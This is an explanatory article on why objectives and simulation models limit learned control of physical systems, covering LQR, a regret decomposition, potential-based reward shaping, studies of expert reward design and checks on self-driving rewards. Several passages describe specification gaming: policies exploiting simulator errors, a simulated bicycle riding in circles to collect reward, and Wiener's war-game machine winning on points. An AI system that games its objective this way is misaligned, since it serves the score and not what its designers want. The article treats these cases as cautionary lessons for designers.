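# Objectives and simulation models as the bottleneck in learned control of real systems

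## What must people specify before a controller can learn?

Learned control is the use of machine learning to find the rule by which a machine steers a physical system. A program tries out many candidate rules and keeps adjusting them towards whatever scores best, whereas in the older approach an engineer writes the rule or derives it from equations. The method applies to robot arms, cars, data-centre cooling and the magnets of fusion machines. People define the score, and they usually also build the simulation in which the program tries out the rules.

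### A cart that has to stay on its mark

Suppose a motor can push a cart either way along a straight track and has to return it to a mark on the floor when people bump into it. Control engineers call the physical system under control, here the cart and its track, the *plant*. The *state* is the information needed now to predict what happens next, which for the cart is its distance $p$ from the mark and its velocity $v$. Distance alone isn't enough, because a cart at rest on the mark and one moving past it are at the same distance but will be in different places a moment later. The *action* is the motor's force $u$. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps observations to actions. It is often a neural network, but "push back in proportion to the distance" is also a policy.

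Training needs a number to improve. The *reward* scores what happened in one time step; a *cost* is the same thing with the sign flipped, so that lower is better. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through a close relative of this cart, a mobile robot pulling up to a docking station, with the reward

$$r_t = -\left(w_1\,p^2 + w_2\,v^2 + w_3\,u^2\right),$$

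where $p$ and $v$ are the values at the end of the step. The robot loses points for being off the mark, for moving, and for using its motor. The three weights are positive numbers that the designer picks. Adding up the rewards of a whole run gives the *return*, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

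The discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the objective because it sets how quickly the weights on future rewards fade. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they fade over roughly 100 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that acts 50 times a second. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 500 actions a second and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, the objective's horizon shrinks to a fifth of a second.

For this reason, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end a run as parts of the problem specification, along with the reward. If every step is penalised and a run stops when the cart hits the end of the track, for example, crashing early can give the smallest total penalty. The reward and these other items together determine how all possible policies rank from best to worst, and changing them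 generally changes the ranking. Knox and colleagues point out that the metric limits how good a result even a perfect optimiser can achieve.

### Learning on the plant, in a simulator, or from a fitted model

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and the action. For a cart of mass $m$ with position $p_t$ and velocity $v_t$, pushed with force $u_t$ over a time step $h$, Newton's law gives the model $p_{t+1} = p_t + h v_t$ and $v_{t+1} = v_t + h u_t/m$. A *simulator* runs such a model step after step to train or test a policy.

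The most direct way to learn a controller is to run trials on the plant itself, without a model or simulator. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) as optimal control with unknown dynamics. He presents it as a game in which the learner picks a policy, runs it for $L$ steps, observes the states and rewards, and picks again, so $m$ runs use $mL$ steps of experience. On a physical cart, each step takes time, and a bad policy can drive the cart into a wall.

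Recht's game works just as well with a simulator in place of the plant, and simulated steps are easier to collect. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define a simulator as software in which actions have no consequences outside the record. This lets researchers run many copies at once, jump back to any chosen state, and draw several outcomes from the same state and action, none of which a plant allows. PQN, an algorithm they discuss, uses up to 1,024 copies. Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish training in a detailed simulator and then moving the policy to hardware from both simulator research for its own sake and learning during deployment. The weak point of this approach is the simulator. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, a policy can do very well in simulation simply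 by exploiting modelling inaccuracies.

The third approach is to fit a model and then plan with it. One pushes the cart at random, records what it does, and chooses the model $\varphi$ that minimises the squared prediction error $\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - \varphi(x_t, u_t)\rVert^2$, where $x$ is the state. One then computes the best policy for $\varphi$ as if it were exact. Recht calls this "solving the wrong problem", though it may work well when the model is close. It can also need very little data. In Recht's test on a simulated object of unit mass, ten time steps of random pushing were enough to estimate the model to three digits and produce a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly without building a model, needed thousands of times as much data. The test strongly favoured model fitting, however, because the system was linear, with two state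 variables and hardly any noise.

The distinction between a simulator and a fitted model has since become less clear. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained robot policies inside a dynamics model learned from data and compared them with policies trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. The policies trained in the learned model did better on every task except closing a drawer, even though the SIMPLER policies had practised on digital copies of the test set-ups. The choice of simulator also determined part of the objective. In SIMPLER, the starting policy finished tasks so rarely that a reward for finishing gave it almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers switched to partial credit.

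### The linear quadratic regulator

One control problem is simple enough to solve exactly, and control theorists use it as a test bench. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and that the cost is quadratic in both. In Recht's notation:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{N}\left(x_t^{\top}Qx_t + u_t^{\top}Ru_t\right) + \tfrac12 x_{N+1}^{\top}Sx_{N+1}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + e_t.$$

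The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves without an applied force, $B$ describes how the force affects the state, and $e_t$ is a random disturbance. $Q$ penalizes deviations from the target, $R$ penalizes effort, and $S$ penalizes the error left at the end. When the engineer knows all the matrices, a short recursion gives the optimal policy, which converges to a fixed linear rule, $u = -Kx$, over a long horizon.

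For the cart, $Q$ holds a weight $q_p$ on position and a weight $q_v$ on velocity, and $R$ is a single number $r$. Lee solves the continuous-time version by hand for a unit mass. The best force is $-k_p\,p - k_d\,v$, with

$$k_p = \sqrt{\frac{q_p}{r}}, \qquad k_d = \sqrt{\frac{q_v + 2\sqrt{r\,q_p}}{r}}.$$

The position term pulls the cart towards its target and the velocity term brakes it. The optimisation produces this braking even when the objective puts no penalty on velocity. With $q_p = 1$, $q_v = 0$ and $r = 1$, a cart at rest one metre from the target gets a push of one newton. If $r$ is raised to 100, the push drops to a tenth of a newton and the cart returns along the same kind of path about three times more slowly. Each controller is optimal for the penalty on motor effort it was given.

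Multiplying $Q$ and $R$ by the same constant doesn't change the optimal controller, because the weights only set how much squared force to trade for a reduction in squared distance. The weights therefore carry units. If the cart's position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, $q_p$ has to shrink by a factor of 10,000 to mean the same thing. With $q_p = 0$, the optimal controller brakes the cart and leaves it wherever it stops. Lee gives a more serious example, a system in which one state grows exponentially and $Q$ puts no weight on it. Doing nothing then keeps the objective at zero, so the "optimal" controller lets the state grow without limit.

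Recht notes that engineers mostly take the dynamics as given but have full discretion over the cost function, and that designing it "tends to be an art form". LQR shows why this matters for learned control in general. Its solver finds the exact optimum for the problem it is given, so any failure on the real system must come from what people specified. If the mass in $B$ is wrong, for example, the formula returns the optimal controller for a cart with that wrong mass.

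### Five places to lose performance

Most real problems have an imperfect objective, an imperfect model and an imperfect optimiser all at once. A little algebra separates them.

Let $r^*$ be the *true objective*, the reward that would capture what people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Let $\hat r$ be the *proxy objective*, the reward they did write. Let $f^*$ be the plant's real dynamics and $\hat f$ the model's. Write $J(\pi, r, f)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ and dynamics $f$. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the best one for $r^*$ on the plant, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training delivers. *Regret* is the true return lost by using $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$. Training in a model works on a different quantity, $J(\pi, \hat r, \hat f)$. To get from one to the other, swap one ingredient at a time, subtracting and adding each intermediate value:

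$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*, r^*, f^*) - J(\hat\pi, r^*, f^*) ={}& \left[J(\pi^*, r^*, f^*) - J(\pi^*, \hat r, f^*)\right] && \text{objective error, ideal policy}\\
&+ \left[J(\pi^*, \hat r, f^*) - J(\pi^*, \hat r, \hat f)\right] && \text{model error, ideal policy}\\
&+ \left[J(\pi^*, \hat r, \hat f) - J(\hat\pi, \hat r, \hat f)\right] && \text{optimisation error}\\
&+ \left[J(\hat\pi, \hat r, \hat f) - J(\hat\pi, \hat r, f^*)\right] && \text{model error, learned policy}\\
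&+ \left[J(\hat\pi, \hat r, f^*) - J(\hat\pi, r^*, f^*)\right] && \text{objective error, learned policy}
\end{aligned}
$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the right-hand side collapses to the left. It is an identity and holds for errors of any size. Regret grows when the specification undervalues the ideal policy and when it flatters the learned one. Any single term can be negative, and optimisation error is never above zero if the optimiser has found the best policy in the model. Training on the plant makes both model terms vanish. (Swapping the model before the objective would give slightly different terms with the same sum.)

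Three papers contain similar splits. A proof in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates a reward term from a transition term in the same way. *POLAR* (2025), on learning medical treatment rules from records, has two model terms and an optimisation term. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) is the most instructive. For learning from a fixed dataset, it gives an exact decomposition into estimation error along the ideal policy's path, estimation error along the learned policy's path, and optimisation error.

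The two estimation errors behave differently. The ideal policy does not depend on the data, so if the estimates are right on average, their errors at that policy average out to zero. The learned policy is the one that looked best according to those same estimates, and it may have looked best because it is good or because the estimates happen to be wrong in its favour. Jin and colleagues show the effect with a one-step choice among actions. In a similar case, suppose one action is worth 1 and this is known almost exactly from the data, while ten others are worth 0 and the data hold a single noisy trial of each, with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, picking the action with the highest estimate gives a worthless one about 82 times in 100.

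The same thing happens with models of physical systems where the training data have gaps. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) bounds the extra cost of the learned policy, relative to a competitor, by the optimisation error plus the model's prediction error multiplied by factors for how far each policy strays from the training data. The competitor's factor is unavoidable, but the learned policy's factor causes trouble because the model may badly underestimate the cost where data are scarce, and optimisation steers the policy towards those states. The same reasoning applies to a flawed reward, where people call the result reward hacking.

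So errors at the learned policy $\hat\pi$ generally deserve the most attention. They are also easier to catch than errors at the ideal policy $\pi^*$, because an engineer can run $\hat\pi$ on the plant, compare its score with the simulator's forecast, and ask people whether they like the result, but can't do this with $\pi^*$. An algorithm can also guard against learned-policy errors by scoring a policy low wherever data are scarce. Jin and colleagues prove that this kind of pessimism removes the learned-policy term, and that no method can remove the ideal-policy term altogether.

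### The bottleneck claim

The claim to be tested is that in learned control of real systems, the objective and the model now limit performance more than the learning algorithm does. An experiment can test this by improving the algorithm with the specification fixed, then improving the reward or the simulator with the algorithm fixed, and comparing how much each change helps on hardware. This is a firmer test than comparing the sizes of the four objective and model terms with the one algorithm term, because adding a constant to the proxy reward can raise one objective term and lower the other without changing behaviour.

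It is unclear whether the algorithm or the simulation model is the greater bottleneck. In Recht's unit-mass test, the choice of algorithm alone changed the data requirement a thousandfold. Pessimism makes the two harder to separate because it is a feature of the algorithm that reduces an error caused by the model. In support of the simulation model as the bottleneck, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fact that an agent can control a tokamak, a type of fusion machine, but not central heating to the difficulty of building simulators. Configuring one that faithfully copies reality can take an engineer months or years. However, the paper assumes that perfect simulators cost too much for most real problems and does not measure this.

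The part of the claim about objectives is much older. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made it in a 1959 lecture that *Science* printed the next year. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that before people use a machine too fast and too irrevocable to interrupt, they must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not just something that resembles it. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to practise in a war game, which would serve as both simulator and objective. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine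 might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener did not think weak learning would keep such machines harmless, because checkers programs of the day could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

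## How do designers turn what they want into a number?

Control engineers usually start from tolerances, because it is easier to say how far a cart may drift than how many points a squared metre is worth. *Bryson's rule* converts tolerances into LQR weights. In the form that Hespanha gives in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, each weight is one over the square of the largest acceptable value:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } x_i)^2}, \qquad r_j = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } u_j)^2}.$$

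If the cart may drift 0.1 m and the motor may push with 10 N, the weights are $q_p = 1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $r = 1/10^2 = 0.01$. Each term of the cost then equals 1 at its limit, so a drift of 0.1 m counts as much as a push of 10 N. The choice of units doesn't affect the cost, because the weight changes to match if the designer works in centimetres instead of metres.

With these weights and none on velocity, Lee's formulas give gains of $k_p = 100$ and $k_d \approx 14$ for a 1 kg cart. A cart at rest 10 cm from its target gets a push of 10 N. At half a metre it gets 50 N, five times what the designer called acceptable, because the weights penalize large forces but don't limit them.

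Hespanha writes that the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of a trial-and-error procedure. The documentation for Wolfram's control software similarly recommends taking the starting weights from the largest admissible values, then iterating. In practice, the engineer looks at the response, decides the motor is working too hard, raises $r$ and solves again.

### Weighted sums and hard limits

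A car or a walking robot has more to balance than distance and force. Designers usually pick a set of measurable features, such as progress, energy use and jerkiness, and add them up with weights:

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n.$$

How precisely designers must set the weights in a reward depends on which terms it includes. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested this on simulated human arms, with tasks such as following a moving target. When the reward had no term for muscular effort, changing the weight on distance over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, since there was little to trade distance against. When the reward included effort, too large a weight on it made the arm fail at the task, and the range of workable weights depended on how the researchers modelled effort.

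The same study found that a bonus for being on target worked better with a small weight in the tracking task. According to the paper, this is likely because the arm could earn the bonus many times in one trial, so even a modest bonus added up to a large share of the return. A designer who compares only the weights will miss this, because the return also depends on how often each term comes up.

With any fixed weight, a policy can break a limit and still score better overall if it gains enough elsewhere. A designer who means 10 N as a real limit can write it as a constraint instead, and minimise the cart's squared distance subject to $|u_t| \le 10$ at every step. The LQR formula then no longer applies, and finding the best action requires constrained optimisation, which many controllers repeat at each time step. Force is easy to limit because the software can cap any command at 10 N. Position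 is harder to limit because, if someone shoves the cart hard enough, no permitted force will keep it within 10 cm, and the constrained problem has no solution.

Learning algorithms often treat a limit as an average. Let $c_t$ be 1 in any step where the cart is more than 10 cm off and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

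A common way to solve the constrained problem is to train on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, raising $\lambda$ while the policy's average cost exceeds the limit $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below $d$. $\lambda$ is a weight like the others, but the algorithm finds it, so the designer only has to choose a physically meaningful limit. The drawbacks are that a limit on the average still allows an occasional run with a very high cost, and that a learner without a model has to exceed the limit to find out where it is.

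### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward, 1 if the robot finished the task and 0 if it didn't, is often the closest to what people want. Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it is zero almost everywhere, and *dense* if it gives graded feedback at nearly every step, as the cart's squared distance does.

Even a sparse reward takes some engineering on real hardware, because something has to detect success. *ENPIRE* (2026), on robots that practise in the real world, describes a camera-based detector that checks whether a zip tie is fastened. A coding agent built the detector, while people supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. Accuracy matters because if the detector mistakes some kinds of loose tie for a fastened one, the robot receives the full reward for leaving ties loose in that way.

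The bigger difficulty is learning from so little feedback. A policy that never succeeds by chance scores zero every time, so its scores don't distinguish near misses from other failures. Even after some successes, the signal is weak far from the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066, and the state one step closer has a value only 1% higher. Small errors in the learner's estimates can therefore make a step in the wrong direction look better. Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Occupancy Reward Shaping* with a simulated robot in a large maze. They calculated the values along expert routes, added a little noise, and counted how often the estimate fell from one step to the next when it should have risen. With a sparse reward, these errors were common even at low noise, and more common on longer routes.

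The obvious dense replacement, a reward for being near the goal, can mislead a learner in a maze because the point closest to the goal in a straight line may be a dead end. When Venugopal and colleagues rewarded straight-line closeness, their learner did worse than with the sparse reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Reward shaping* means adding reward terms that guide learning but are not part of what the designer wants. The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each circle that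 led towards the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, reduces the problem to a row of states with the goal at one end. Each ordinary step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If a bonus of 3 is added for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this loop any number of times and still collect the 100 points afterwards, so a policy can always score higher by adding another loop.

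The paper behind the slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), solved this by tying the bonus to a *potential*, a number $\Phi(s)$ that the designer assigns to each state according to how promising it looks. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential in Klassen's row rises by 3 with each state and there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. A step forward still nets 2, but a step back now costs 4, and the pair loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus. In general, over a run of $T$ steps the bonuses cancel in pairs:

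$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and the run ends where it began, the right-hand side is zero, so no loop can produce a bonus.

With discounting, the bonuses around a loop no longer sum to exactly zero, but this is harmless. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$. A bicycle standing still 10 metres away then gets $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ points per step. Over an endless run, its discounted bonuses add up to 10, the same total it would get for riding to the goal and staying there. In general, the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the run starts, not on the policy.

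So shaping of this form shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

If a run ends when the bicycle falls over, the term $\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, and falling near the goal may give a higher return than falling far from it. The remedy, given in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), is to set the potential to zero in every state where a run can end. The paper, which uses a vision-language model to supply the potentials, also notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a designer can keep improving it.

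### How much shaping helps

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how soon an algorithm will find it. In principle, a good potential makes the task almost trivial. Klassen points out that if $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return obtainable from $s$, every state in the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero, so the learner can identify a good action from its immediate reward. Designers don't know that function, so they approximate it. In a grid where each step earns a reward of $-1$ and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. They reported that potentials of this kind greatly reduced learning time.

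Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping can speed up learning. For several standard algorithms, a learner that receives the shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates, so shaping in effect provides a first guess at those values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the usefulness of shaping depends on the learner's other starting values and on the size of the task's own rewards. They also show that adding a constant to the potential can improve learning without changing which states the potential favours.

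On complicated machines, potential-based shaping sometimes speeds up learning only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ways of shaping the reward for a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based form hardly sped up learning. But this form was far less sensitive than ordinary bonuses to the scale of the shaping terms, which saves the designer a lot of tuning.

In recent work, Venugopal and colleagues try to learn the guidance from logged data. They fit a model of which states tend to follow each state and action in the log, and reward actions whose likely futures lie close to the goal. With the same learning algorithm, the average success rate on 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks rose from 20.0% with a sparse reward to 44.2% with the learned one. It rose from 0% to 56% in the largest maze, but only from 18% to 19% on a big puzzle with noisy data. Their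 proof that the best policy stays the same assumes, among other things, that the logged data cover the task well enough, and it doesn't use the cancelling sum.

Logs can also mislead when they come from a machine with better sensors, because its actions depended on things that the new learner can't see. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, reproduced this by hiding some of the measurements, such as the thigh angle of a simulated hopping robot. They computed an optimistic upper bound on each state's value, rather than estimating the value directly from the log, and used the bound as the potential. The bound assumes that actions missing from the log might have gone very well. For the hopper without its thigh angle, the average best score went from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with all its sensors.

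Across 18 such settings, the mean score was 1.29 times that of a learner without shaping. The median was only 1.09, and one setting where shaping nearly quadrupled a very low score pulled the mean up. Two simpler ways of learning a potential from the same logs averaged 0.96 and 0.85, which is worse than no shaping. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training stopped after a fixed number of steps and a bad first guess slows learning. A learner with memory and no shaping had a higher mean, 1.93, but a median of 0.89, because it did very well on some robots and failed on others.

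Juliani and colleagues also point out that shaping has little effect on learning in some algorithms, including the widely used PPO. These algorithms judge an action by the sum of rewards over many later steps, and the shaping terms in that sum mostly cancel, for the same reason that they cancel round a loop.

Potential-based shaping doesn't fix a wrong reward, because it preserves the best policy for that reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning treatment from medical records, makes this point about rewards based on whether the patient died. Preserving the best policy is useful only if mortality alone defines ideal care. The researchers didn't think it did, so they used potentials to build a different objective.

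### What experts do when they write a reward

Potential-based shaping has been available since 1999, but most people write rewards by trying something, looking at the result and changing the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their latest reward, and 92% had used trial and error (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars had used it too.

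Booth and colleagues tested the effects of this practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the correct reward is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is.

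| Reward | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms |
| From the large comparison | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | About 47 fed steps per run with $\gamma = 0.8$, about 6 with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| From an expert's session | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | About 28 fed steps per run with one algorithm, about 3 with another |
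| One expert's choice | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | The best policy drinks for ever |

In the first study, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, which they generated by choosing each number from nine values and dropping the rewards that were obviously wrong. They trained agents on every reward function with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked the functions by the true score that the agents collected during training. When they changed a setting and ranked the functions again, the two rankings hardly agreed, so a function's rank depended heavily on the settings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and 0.11 between two learning rates.

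The discount-factor results are weaker evidence than they look, because changing $\gamma$ changes the objective itself, so the ranking should change somewhat anyway. The 0.11 is stronger evidence because changing the learning rate leaves the objective the same. Another comparison tested four learning algorithms with 107 expert-written rewards, and agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

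Tuning a reward for one algorithm makes it harder to test whether the objective or the algorithm is the bottleneck. When a designer then swaps in another algorithm, performance may fall even if the new one is better. Knox and colleagues warned that such comparisons favour the algorithm used during tuning. A fair experiment would have to tune the reward separately for each algorithm, or score them all on a true objective that nobody tunes.

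In the second study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to produce the best agent they could by choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 rewards on average, and 97% added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

Booth and colleagues found that 53% of participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task. They computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and compared its true score with that of the policy for the correct reward, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain the failures. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners.

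Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure needs more caution. It refers to 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. A person counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat their final one with any of three standard algorithms by a margin equivalent to four fed steps per 200-step run. With about four rewards per person and three algorithms, there were many chances for this to happen. Some of the differences were still large. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 points with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

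### Scoring moments and adding them up

The participants thought aloud as they worked, so Booth and colleagues could look for the cause in what they said. Most (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a matching number. Being fed and not thirsty is best and gets 1, being hungry and thirsty is worst and gets −1, and the other two fall in between. These numbers are sensible for judging single moments, but a learning algorithm adds them up over the whole run, so a mildly good situation that the agent can prolong indefinitely may earn a higher total than a very good one that takes effort to reach.

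The expert's reward in the last row of the table shows how. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. On a lucky trip, the agent walks nine steps at 0.3 points each, eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, and walks nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 each. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps. Standing at the water and drinking earns up to 8.4 points in the same time, without the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food. The expert gave being hungry but not thirsty a positive reward and ranked it above being fed but thirsty, which was enough to make staying at the water and never eating the best policy.

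Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them noticed this problem, remarking that the agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food.

In their results, Booth and colleagues call this way of thinking the main cause of bad rewards, but in their discussion they call it a "candidate cause". The more cautious wording seems right, because nobody has yet taught half of a group of designers to think in sums and compared their rewards with the other half's. Also, 25 people ranked situations but only 16 wrote invalid rewards, so at least nine of the rankers wrote valid ones. Still, the arithmetic shows how the mistake leads to the failure, and it also explains why the bicycle kept circling.

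### When trial and error is legitimate

Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate to design rewards by trial and error in two situations. The first is tuning a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the problem, not part of the problem itself. The second is when designers learn something about what they want by observing the learned behaviour. For example, if passengers in a test car feel sick and nobody had thought to include comfort, the reward should change. Knox and colleagues object to changing the problem statement just because the current algorithm can solve another problem more easily.

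An engineer who iterates on Bryson's weights is mostly changing them for the right reason, which is to specify the desired behaviour more accurately. The LQR solver is exact, so the weights don't have to compensate for a weak optimiser, and the engineer learns from each round whether 10 cm and 10 N were the right tolerances. In deep reinforcement learning, a designer who sees a bad policy can't easily tell whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short, and the same edit to the reward may be fixing either problem.

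Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that people may tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm. In a driving example from Knox and colleagues, a realistic penalty for collisions may be so large that a car early in training learns only to stay parked. The designer can start with a small penalty and raise it step by step as the driving improves, until it matches the one in the task definition. The final policy is then trained with the full penalty, and the task definition keeps the realistic value throughout.

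## How can an objective be checked before training?

A designer can test a reward with pencil and paper by imagining a few runs, calculating the return of each, and checking whether the returns rank the runs as people would. The test doesn't use a learning algorithm, so a wrong ranking must come from the objective.

Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on learned driving. They examined ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers. In the 2023 journal version of their survey, failing any of the first five checks shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

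| Check | What to look for | Result for learned driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, none of those examined in detail with a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Two runs that the reward ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards prefer a crash to a parked car |
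| 3. Indifference point | More tolerance for risk than people would accept | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but not to the reward | All 10 rewards lack at least one |
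| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that only help the learning algorithm | All 8 teams that described their process used trial and error |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the problem specification | 9 of 10 papers |

The loophole check needs a trained policy to look at, but a designer can do most of the others at a desk.

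Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, and eight of them used reward shaping. The shaping terms penalised things like changing lanes or turning the steering wheel, and one paper rewarded overtaking. Good drivers often behave in the ways these terms encourage, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. None of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms changed which policy was best, although potential-based shaping would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same.

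### A crash or a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could calculate returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher return. Five of the nine are shown here.

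| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, the survey prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The value here includes it, and it agrees with the survey's final result.)

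In most of the failed cases, the car earns points at every step and loses only a few in a collision. The highway car earns 1 point per step at top speed and loses 10 for a collision. At 30 steps a second, which Knox and colleagues had to assume, it regains those 10 points in a third of a second. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car regains by driving 0.02 millimetres. Ending up entirely in the wrong lane subtracts another 2 points, which it regains in two metres.

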